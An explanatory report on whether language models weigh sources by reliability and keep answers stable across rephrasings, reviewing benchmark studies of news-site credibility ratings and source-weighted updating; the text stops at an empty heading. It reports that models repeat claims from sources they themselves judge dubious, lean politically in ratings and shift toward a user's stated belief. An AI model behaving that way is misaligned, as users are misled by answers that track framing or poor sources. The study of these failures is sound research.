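# How Well AI Systems Judge the Reliability of Their Sources, and How Far Their Answers Depend on the Phrasing of a Question

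## What should move an AI system's answer, and what should not?

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Language models are the core of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look up facts, summarise research and analyse data. An assistant may draw much of its answer from web pages it has just found, some of them inaccurate, and users phrase the same question in different ways. A sound answer to a factual question should therefore depend on how reliable those pages are, and it should not change when the same question is worded differently. Both requirements need a standard for how much a given piece of evidence should change an answer, which probability theory provides.

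### How a language model arrives at an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and supplies nothing else, the parameters alone make "Canberra" likely. A model's prior is the answer it gives from memory in this way, before it sees the evidence in question.

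Retrieval means searching the web or a collection for documents and adding them to the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it answers. Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the user's words, the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and the retrieved text as a single sequence of tokens. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on every part of this sequence when it calculates the next token. The calculation has no separate term for trustworthiness. If a model gives a rumour site less weight than a statistics office, it does so because a name, a web address or a style of writing triggers patterns it learned in training.

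The same prompt can also give different answers on different runs. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a customer-service system chooses its next step. Looking up the order has a probability of 0.637, passing the case to a human 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and refusing 0.019. Software often picks at random according to such probabilities, so in this example more than a third of runs would choose something other than looking up the order. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Halving it from the standard value raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and doubling it lowers the probability to 0.453. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can lead to a different answer.

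Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes that order. In the company's own test, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 distinct completions, according to a summary of the post on OpenAI's community forum. With temperature above 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise has little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain. A retrieved page may also have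 changed between runs. Different answers to two wordings are therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered until someone has compared them with repeated runs of a single wording.

### What makes a source reliable

A source's reliability is how often its statements are accurate. *Knowledge-Based Trust*, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015), defines it as the probability that a web source gives the correct value for a fact, provided it gives one, so a site isn't penalized for containing few facts. The team extracted 2.8 billion statements from the web and estimated the accuracy of statements and sources together, because a statement is more likely to be correct if its source is accurate, and vice versa.

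The researchers then compared these accuracy estimates with PageRank, Google's score for a page's standing in the network of links, which mostly reflects popularity. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the two scores were almost unrelated. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of the web by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked 100 sites with high estimated accuracy by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above the middle of the scale. The data are from 2014, but the distinction between popularity and accuracy still applies.

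Reliability also differs from authority and relevance. Authority is the standing of a source, such as a ministry or an academic journal. It is a reason to expect accuracy, but ministries also publish errors, and anyone can imitate an official tone. Relevance is how well a document fits the question. A page can address the user's exact question and answer it wrongly, and a search that selects only for relevance will still give the model that page.

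A source's reliability depends on the subject. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) gives the example of Drugs.com, which deserves more credence on drugs than on films, and notes that nobody has large-scale ratings by source and subject. Researchers instead use expert ratings of whole outlets. The company NewsGuard, for example, scores news sites on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion, and treats a total below 60 out of 100 as unreliable (*Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*). *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) shows that different raters agree well with one another, which makes the ratings usable in experiments. But a score of 90 does not mean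 that a site is right 90% of the time, and the score reflects good practice as well as accuracy.

### How far a source should move an answer

Suppose a model is asked whether a town's population fell last year, and before reading anything it puts the probability of "yes" at 20%. It then retrieves a report that the population fell, from a source that is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. In 100 such questions, the true answer would be yes in 20, and the source would correctly report yes in 18 of those. The true answer would be no in the other 80, and the source would wrongly report yes in 8 of those. That makes 26 reports of yes, of which 18 are correct, so the model's probability should rise to 18/26, or about 69%.

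If the source is right only 60% of the time, it reports yes correctly in 12 of the 20 cases and wrongly in 32 of the 80. Then 12 of its 44 yes reports are correct, so the probability should rise only to about 27%.

This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. For a source that is right with probability r, the ratio is r/(1 − r). The prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

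| Source is right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "yes" after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 69% |
| 99% | 99 | 96% |

Suppose a model moves to the same figure whichever source it reads. If that figure is 50%, it is 19 points too low after the good source and 23 points too high after the poor one. If it is 69%, it is right after the good source but 42 points too high after the poor one. A model that moves equally for both sources is therefore wrong about at least one of them. An experimenter can establish this without knowing whether the town really shrank or whether 20% was a sensible starting point, as long as the prior and the claim stay the same and the two sources really differ in reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure source discernment, which means changing one's answer more for a reliable source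 than for an unreliable one.

The calculation assumes that the source's reliability is known, but it seldom is. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, give the correct way to update when only the source's track record is available. If every level of reliability was equally likely at the outset, a source with c correct and w incorrect reports has an expected reliability of (c + 1)/(c + w + 2). For a source with nine correct reports out of ten, that is 83%, and the town's 20% should rise to 56% instead of 69%. For one with ninety out of a hundred, it is 89%, and the 20% should rise to 67%.

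Five or six independent 60% sources, all reporting yes, would match one 90% source. But websites that copy a single 60% report add no observation of their own, so the answer should stay at 27% however many there are. Huang and colleagues tested this on two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, after training them on the correct probabilities for cases of this type. Eight successive relays of old evidence still shifted the models' scores by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move an answer from 27% to 51%. The models barely distinguished a report presented as a copy from the same report presented as a new observation. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards and the evidence was synthetic, so the size of the error may be different in a commercial assistant.

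### Paraphrase, framing and new information

Only new information should change an AI system's answer to a factual question. Suppose the question "Did the town's population fall last year?" becomes "The town's only large employer closed in January. Did the population fall last year?" The added sentence is more probable if the population fell than if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is above 1 and the answer should move. A paraphrase, such as "Did the number of people living in the town go down last year?", has the same meaning as the original question, so its ratio is exactly 1. A framing presents the same facts in another light or hints at the expected answer, as in "The town can't really have shrunk last year, can it?" Its ratio is also 1, provided the slant is not evidence about the town.

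Framing and information are not always easy to separate. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it shrank" about a place's population may live there and know. It is reasonable for an AI system to agree a little more with such a user, but agreeing with whatever any user seems to believe is sycophancy. To test the effect of framing alone, an experimenter has to choose hints that carry no information about the answer. Framing may properly change the tone of an answer or which facts come first, but it should not change the probability the system assigns to the population having fallen.

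Wording sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when someone paraphrases or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning, and a framing effect is the same kind of change when someone frames the prompt differently. An answer that looks stable now can still depend on form. Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start. Under Bayes' rule, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but one more head should move the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. How firmly a model holds an answer should depend on the evidence behind it, not on how that evidence is written down.

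The form of the evidence affected how much weight models gave it in *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The experiments gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses as either a list of outcomes or a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal reasoner would give the original evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses as a list and between 9 and 151 as a count, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The choice of question also affected the weighting. When the prompt stated a rate for the coin outright, no new evidence moved the answer to one question, but for another question with the same correct answer, the models treated the stated rate as equivalent to 54 tosses.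 Coin tosses have the advantage of an exact right answer, which most research questions lack.

Bayes' rule lets us measure a model's responses to sources and to wording on the same scale. Suppose the model has read the good source and correctly gives an answer of 69%, but drops to 60% when a user rephrases the question. In odds, that is a fall from 2.25 to 1.5, which is how far the answer should fall if the 60% source contradicted the good one. The rephrasing contains no evidence, so the answer should not have changed. A model that treats the two sources alike makes the opposite mistake, because it underreacts to a real difference in the evidence.

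Making a model less sensitive to phrasing does not necessarily make it more sensitive to the reliability of its sources. A model that never changed its answer would pass every paraphrase test and ignore every source, good or bad. Huang and colleagues recognized this risk when they trained models to disregard copies, and they checked separately that the models still responded to new observations. Too much sensitivity to phrasing and too little to sources also do not cancel out. If a change of phrasing moves an answer by nine points and a change of source moves it by two, the reader learns more about how the question was phrased than about the evidence.

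For someone who gathers evidence with AI, this is an ordinary measurement problem. The focus groups on health questions in Zhou, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models as Information Sources* (2025) found that users often cannot trace where a statement came from, and that the formal style can sound authoritative whatever its basis. Ji and colleagues list data collection, data cleaning and analysis among the statistical tasks that models can take on. If a model extracts figures from 5,000 reports and gives a press release as much weight as an audited account, its errors will all run in the same direction, and a larger sample will not average them away. If the prompt's wording changes how the model classifies borderline cases, then the wording is an analytic choice on which competent analysts can differ, like the choice of control variables, though few would record it as one. These risks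 grow with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as search or code. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a small difference in the text an agent generates can become a different search query, and the agent then reasons from different documents.

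## Can models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones when asked?

The simplest way to test whether a language model recognises reliable sources is to name a website and ask the model to rate its reliability. Researchers have done this for thousands of news sites and compared the answers with experts' ratings. Models distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones far better than chance, but some rate many reliable outlets as unreliable. It is also hard to tell whether a model is assessing a source or recalling what someone else wrote about it.

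### The experts' ratings

Most of these studies rely on NewsGuard or on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose staff rate outlets for factual reporting and political leaning. Lin and colleagues compared these two with four other sets of ratings, including one by Ad Fontes Media and a list of 60 sites scored by professional fact-checkers. The rank correlation between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means that both sets put the sites in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The table shows some of the sites' scores on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

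| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The raters agree more about how sites rank than about the cutoff between reliable and unreliable. The fact-checkers put 80% of their sites below 0.60 and Ad Fontes Media put only 29% there, partly because the two lists contain different sites. The raters sometimes disagree outright, as with Common Dreams.

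Lin and colleagues estimated each site's missing ratings from the existing ones, then combined them all into a single weighted score that captures 68% of the variation. The score covers 11,520 sites, but no organisation had rated more than 8,178 of them, so many scores rest partly on estimates. Each score also describes a whole site, so even a correct one can mislead about a particular page, because poor sites often republish accurate agency reports.

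### Six models and 2,286 news sites

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, of which NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked each model to label each site "reliable" or "unreliable", without defining either word, and to give the site's political leaning and keywords explaining the label.

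The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These errors matter more when most of the sites are reliable. If an analyst used a model with GPT-4o mini's error rate to filter 100 sites, 90 of them reliable, it would reject about 29 reliable sites. Even if it also rejected all ten unreliable ones, about three quarters of the rejected sites would be reliable.

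For 916 of the sites, the researchers could also compare the models' verdicts with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which has a middle category. Agreement was often above 90% for sites rated high or low in credibility. Of the middle-category sites, GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is the correct answer for a site in the middle, so these figures mainly show how strict each model is.

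The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues sampled 40 sites from every combination of leaning and NewsGuard verdict, so the number of sites in each group can't explain this. But they did not balance quality within the groups. If the reliable right-leaning outlets score closer to NewsGuard's 60-point threshold than the others, some of the extra rejections are errors on borderline cases.

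Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, largely avoided this problem by subtracting the experts' score from the model's score for each site. Seven of the nine models they tested still favoured left-leaning outlets, so the lean is probably real, at least relative to these experts.

The keywords suggest a possible cause. For reliable sites, the models in Loru and colleagues' study listed terms about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and two of them often picked out "local news". For unreliable sites, the words they took from the homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that only summarised a site's content overlapped considerably between the two groups. Loru and colleagues think the models respond to vocabulary that tends to accompany misinformation in their training data, so a reliable conservative newspaper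 can look like a conspiracy site to them.

That is plausible, but the keywords can't establish it. A model lists them as reasons along with its verdict, and they may not include whatever produced the verdict. A better test would be to change the words on a homepage and check whether the verdict changes.

### Ratings from the name alone

Loru and colleagues also tested the models with only the web address, and the models could still achieve most of what they had achieved with the homepage. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. F1 combines the share of relevant sites a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

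Yang and Menczer gave models only the sites' addresses from the start. In the current version of their study, 2024 versions of nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google rated 7,523 sites from Lin and colleagues' list. A model could give any score from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it did not know the site. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the combined expert score. That is a moderate correlation, though some pairs of expert rating sets agree no better.

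The models agreed with one another much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.79. Yang and Menczer guess that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which they have in common. If so, the majority view of three models gives an analyst much less assurance than that of three independent experts. More capable models were no closer to the experts in this study. The older GPT-3.5 also reached 0.50, and o1-mini, which OpenAI trained for complex reasoning, made the most blatant errors of OpenAI's models.

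Adding one sentence that gave the model a political identity could shift its ratings. All nine models favoured right-leaning outlets when assigned a Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning outlets when assigned a Democratic one. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that plays a role on request is following instructions. It would be a fault if an assistant inferred its user's politics from earlier conversation and adjusted its rating of a newspaper to match, because the newspaper's accuracy doesn't depend on who is asking.

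### Authority measured by links

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which has the largest set of websites, tested how well five small open-weight models (8 to 32 billion parameters) judge the authority of 10,000 sites of all kinds, including government, education and shopping sites. The answer key was PageRank, which scores a site by how other sites link to it. Dong and colleagues had found these scores to be almost unrelated to how often a source is right, so AuthorityBench does not measure whether models can identify accurate sources.

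The answer key also doesn't match the prompt, which defined authority as "credibility, professionalism, official certification, or public recognition". A model that marked down a popular gossip site for poor credibility would have lost points even though it followed the prompt. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a respected specialist blog can have a lower PageRank than a general news aggregator.

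Subject to those reservations, Qwen3-32B did best, with a correlation of 0.75 when it scored sites two at a time by name. Larger models generally did better. Adding text from the sites often made the rankings worse. When the models scored ten sites at once, it lowered Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.66 to 0.27 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suspect that long, varied texts lead models to focus on style. The text did help with pairs of sites close in rank, where Qwen3-32B chose correctly 37% of the time from the names alone and 73% with the text. On pairs far apart in rank, it was right more than 99% of the time from the names alone.

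Authority in this sense can still be useful. Yao and colleagues compiled 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages. Qwen3-14B answered 58% of the questions correctly when given all ten pages, 77% when given only the page from the site it judged most authoritative, and 52% when given only the page it judged most relevant. The other four models also did better with only the most authoritative page than with all ten. The gain would probably be smaller for an ordinary search, because the researchers deliberately mixed high-ranking and low-ranking sites on subjects where misinformation is common.

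### Knowledge of a source or memory of a rating

A model that gives Reuters a high score may have learned that other journalists rely on Reuters from many articles, or it may have learned the rating from the Reuters entry on Media Bias/Fact Check. For a famous outlet the score is the same either way, and a study that uses Media Bias/Fact Check as its answer key will count both cases as successes.

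Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, looked for signs of the second route. They asked three open-weight models about 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' answers on factual reporting correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings at 0.80 to 0.93, well above the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's study. They then searched the models' explanations for the names of the rating sources. GPT-oss-120b mentioned one in 1.8% of its explanations, usually Media Bias/Fact Check, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 0.04%. The researchers concluded that both models had seen expert ratings in training.

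Mixtral 8x7B never mentioned a rating source, yet its correlations were 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 for the German ones. It may have rated the outlets without relying on published ratings, or it may have reproduced ratings it had learned without citing them. Counting mentions can't show which explanation is right.

Either of two differences in method could have raised the high correlations that Wenzel Neves and colleagues found. They averaged each model's answers over many prompts, and they used ratings that experts had actually given, whereas Yang and Menczer's benchmark was partly estimated. The fame of the outlets may also have contributed, since opinion surveys had already asked the public about all 47, though Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its rating. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports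 a correlation of 0.88 between a vision-language model's ratings and Media Bias/Fact Check, but with only eight news brands, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

Sites created after a model was trained make a cleaner test, since the model can't have learned anything about them. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, included 30 such sites in a collection of 300. They first tried an existing method that relies heavily on a model's existing knowledge of an outlet. It assigned the correct factuality level, out of five, to 85% of the sites, and most of its errors were among the 30 new ones. This shows that the method depends on memory of either the outlet or its rating, but doesn't show which.

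The paper's new method hides the site's name. Llama 3.3 70B checks each article against search results, and a simple decision tree converts the share of accurate, mixed and misleading articles into a rating for the site. This got 90% of the ratings right, and 95% when recent articles counted for more. Accuracy overstates how well all of these methods work, because some factuality levels are much more common than others. With every level weighted equally, the F1 score was 0.68 for the older method, 0.71 for the new one, and 0.80 for the new one with extra weight on recent articles. The collection averages about 84 articles per site, far more than an assistant reads before answering a question.

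If a model is only recalling a published rating, an analyst would do better to consult the list itself, which has a date and a stated method. The rating the model recalls may predate a change in the source's owner or editor.

The newest model in the audits by Loru, Yang, Yao, Wenzel Neves and their co-authors is GPT-oss-120b, released in August 2025. The commercial models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these figures should not be used to estimate their performance. Anyone who wants to rely on a current model's ratings can first test it on a sample of sites that experts have scored, preferably including some recent sites.

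### Small outlets and other languages

Models often either decline to rate little-known sites or rate them wrongly. In Yang and Menczer's audit, the larger models in each company's range more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while the smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is better, provided that whoever uses the ratings doesn't treat a missing score as a low one.

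Outside the United States, the benchmarks for judging models are weaker. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models to rate the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.45 with human ratings and 0.72 with one another. The human ratings came from 32 people in journalism and media studies, mostly young, and every outlet scored between 0.60 and 1.00. Such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation, and with only 20 outlets, the 95% confidence interval around a single model's correlation of 0.45 would run from about 0 to 0.75. The effect of model size is unclear because the abstract reports that larger models often refused to rate an outlet for lack of information, while the introduction reports that they rated more outlets.

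Language made some difference even for large European outlets. In a study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b gave a usable answer to 93.6% of English prompts and 89.0% of German ones, and refused the rest. Loru and colleagues had AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 27 Italian outlets. The agents read each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, then scored it on criteria such as factual accuracy and transparency of ownership. They identified every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable but again had trouble recognizing the reliable ones, so reading more of the site did not stop them from being too suspicious. Fifty Italian volunteers who followed the same steps matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance.

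Developers already use ratings of this kind to grade other AI systems. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents that write research reports, has a language model rate each website cited in a report on a scale of 1 to 10, then averages the ratings. If the model underrates a small regional newspaper, an agent will lose points for citing it, even when it is the best local source for a claim.

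## Do models use that judgement when they answer?

A model can rate the New York Times above an anonymous forum and still copy a figure from the forum when it answers a question. Rating sources is a separate step from weighing their claims, and users of an AI assistant usually see only the result of the second step. Researchers have tested that step by giving models good and bad sources and recording how the answers change. Models released up to 2025 mostly gave source quality less weight than their own ratings implied. Among models from 2026, some always side with the source that has the better record when two sources disagree, while others ignore the records altogether.

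### Encyclopedia articles and fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used 600 invented American government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know about them from training. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the forums Reddit and 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts of unknown origin. Each document had a label naming its supposed source. In one case, the encyclopedia article put an institute's annual budget at $11 billion, while a character in a fan-fiction story remembered reading that it was $9.5 billion.

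Ten models had to do three things with these documents:

- **Ignore a dubious source.** The model received one dubious document among 15 irrelevant web pages, and a question that only the dubious document answered. The right response was "I don't know".
- **Resolve a contradiction.** The model received a good document and a dubious one with slightly different figures, and had to give the good document's figure.
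- **Write a summary.** The good and the dubious document each contained a fact of its own, and the model had to leave out the dubious one.

Every prompt included an instruction to evaluate the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The table shows how often six of the models failed, averaged over the dubious documents from 4chan, fan fiction and unknown origins.

| Model | Answered from a dubious source alone | Failed to resolve a contradiction | Put the dubious fact in a summary |
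|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 52% | 7% | 10% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 99% | 4% | 25% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 97% | 3% | 31% |
| o3 (reasoning) | over 99% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 17% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning off) | 93% | 16% | 61% |

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did clearly better at resolving contradictions. Their advantage was smaller in the summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o. With a single dubious document, only Gemini had any real advantage. Size made little difference within a model family. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was hardly better than the version with 4 billion.

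The models made these mistakes even though they could recognise bad sources. When o3 had two figures to choose from, it gave the good document's figure 94% of the time, so it could tell the documents apart. When it had only the dubious document, it repeated that document's figure almost every time. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could identify the better sources when asked separately, and some did so even while making the mistake. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the fan fiction.

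The rates for a single dubious document probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The prompt required the models to write only the answer, so they couldn't add a warning such as "according to a story on fanfiction.net". A model may also have treated the task as a reading exercise, in which the document's figure is the right answer. The summaries are closer to what an analyst might ask for, and in them the models could omit a fact or qualify it.

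The scoring of contradictions also counts "I don't know" as an error, just like repeating the false detail. In the follow-up with real news, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from sites that fact-checkers considered unreliable, then inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 29% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24% of a smaller sample. But Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it rarely copied the worse article. When the researchers asked it to explain, it usually named Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still declined to give the Reuters answer. In those cases Gemini failed to use its own judgement, though this is less harmful than repeating a false detail.

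### A trial with two answers

Analysts more often need to decide how seriously to take a claim from one news site than to choose between Britannica and fan fiction. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested models on this kind of decision in July 2026 with Learn2Discern, a benchmark of 4,248 questions with numerical answers and 132 news sites. Half the sites score above 0.7 on the combined expert rating by Lin and colleagues, and half score below. The questions come from trivia collections, real web searches, World Bank statistics and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The test covered thirteen models and about 670,000 trials.

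Suppose a model is asked how many countries there are in Africa and answers 50, when the correct answer is 54. The experimenters produce a claim by multiplying the correct answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Doubling it gives 108. They then tell the model that one of the 132 sites, which they name, "said the answer is 108", and ask for its answer again. If the second answer is 60, the answer has moved by 10. Across trials, the experimenters attribute the same mixture of true and false claims to reliable and unreliable sites, so they can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

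Three measures describe how well a model responds. Call the first answer p₁, the second p₂, the claim c and the truth t.

**Source discernment** is the rank correlation between the size of the move, |p₁ − p₂|, and the expert rating of the site.

**Truth discernment** is the rank correlation between how far the model moves its answer and how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer, |p₁ − t| − |c − t|. For the claim of 108 countries, this improvement is 4 − 54 = −50, so the model should stay near 50. For a claim of 54, it is 4 − 0 = 4, so the model should move.

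**Correct defence** is the share of correct first answers that the model keeps when shown a false claim, or 1 − P(p₂ ≠ p₁ | p₁ = t, c ≠ t).

| Measure | Possible range | Lowest of the 13 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | −1 to 1 | 0.02 (Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.06 (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) |
| Truth discernment | −1 to 1 | −0.25 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.22 (GPT-5) |
| Correct defence | 0 to 1 | 0.53 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.92 (GPT-5) |

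The site's reliability had almost no effect on how far any of the models moved. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials that shared a question and a multiplier but named different sites. The models moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of the pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Correct defence needs to be read alongside the other two measures, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. GPT-5 also had the best truth discernment, so its high score for correct defence doesn't just reflect a tendency to keep its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest on both. Its truth discernment was negative, meaning it tended to change its answer more in response to claims that made the answer worse.

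To find out whether these measures matter to the public, Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American chatbot users, with quotas for age and sex. Almost all (96%) agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for reliable sources, though only the 144 people who saw a corrected version of the example are counted in this figure. 93% agreed that it should change its answer more for claims that bring it closer to the truth, and 84% that it should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. Between 74% and 88% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke one of these principles. The survey shows that people want this behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the principles are sound. Keeping correct answers is also hard in practice, because there is no way to know in advance which of a chatbot's answers are correct.

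### Misjudged sources and unused judgements

A model may show low source discernment because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them well but does not act on that judgement. Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguished these causes by asking the model to score the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its second answer.

The models' scores correlated at 0.41 with the expert ratings, so misjudgement is part of the explanation. This is a little below the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found for news sites of all kinds. The researchers then replaced the expert ratings with the models' own scores and recalculated source discernment, which rose from 0.089 to 0.46. A model that moved strictly in line with its own scores would in principle get 1, so the models were far from consistent even with their own scores.

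If experts' ratings were related to a model's moves only through the model's own scores, the two moderate correlations would combine into a weak one of roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation is lower, at 0.089, perhaps because a model's score for the same site varies from trial to trial. Better knowledge of news sites would therefore help only to a limited extent unless models also used it more.

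The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much the model's answers depend on its judgement of the source. The model scored the site after it was given the claim, so an absurd claim could have both lowered the score and kept the model from changing its answer. Some of the correlation would then reflect the model's assessment of the claim rather than the source. Asking for the score in a separate conversation would avoid this.

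In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models contradictory facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source such as a newspaper or a private individual. They measured how far the attributions shifted the models' answers, then separately asked the models which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference went in the same direction as the answers but was stronger. In another 38, it went in the opposite direction. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to side with younger people over older ones in their answers, but rated the older people as more credible when asked. An analyst who asks a model which sources it trusts would therefore misjudge which source it favours in its answers in about one comparison in five. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and some are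 very small.

### Prompts, size and age

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried four alternatives to their basic prompt.

| Instruction to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | Improved both truth-related measures |
| Score the site's reliability, then move accordingly | Improved source discernment |
| Treat the claim as evidence in a Bayesian update, weighted by reliability | Improved source discernment but lowered truth discernment |
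| Check whether the first answer was correct before changing it | Improved correct defence |

Each instruction mostly improved what it mentioned. The Bayesian instruction made the models update too much in general, so they gave up more of their correct answers. Referring to probability theory therefore doesn't guarantee sound updating. Even with the instruction to score the site first, source discernment reached only the 0.089 mentioned above, compared with about 0.03 over all trials.

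Newer models were better at judging claims but not at using sources. Truth discernment rose by 0.12 to 0.16 in all four comparisons of an older model with a newer one from the same company. Source discernment rose by 0.03 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, fell by almost as much from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and otherwise hardly changed. Larger models also had better truth discernment than smaller ones in three of four pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose 14-billion-parameter version did much worse than its 7-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had higher source discernment than their "mini" versions, but by less than 0.03.

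Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible claim, but that weighing a source also requires specific knowledge about it. That would explain the trend, though the models' own scores show that they had some of this knowledge and made limited use of it.

The models tended to make more good moves relative to bad ones where their first answers were already more accurate (a correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set). Their first answers were also much more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. If the two patterns go together, a model will handle retrieved evidence worst for the countries where an analyst most needs it. The correlation can't show that a lack of knowledge causes bad updating, because some question sets may be harder both to answer and to update on.

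### How much the near-zero result means

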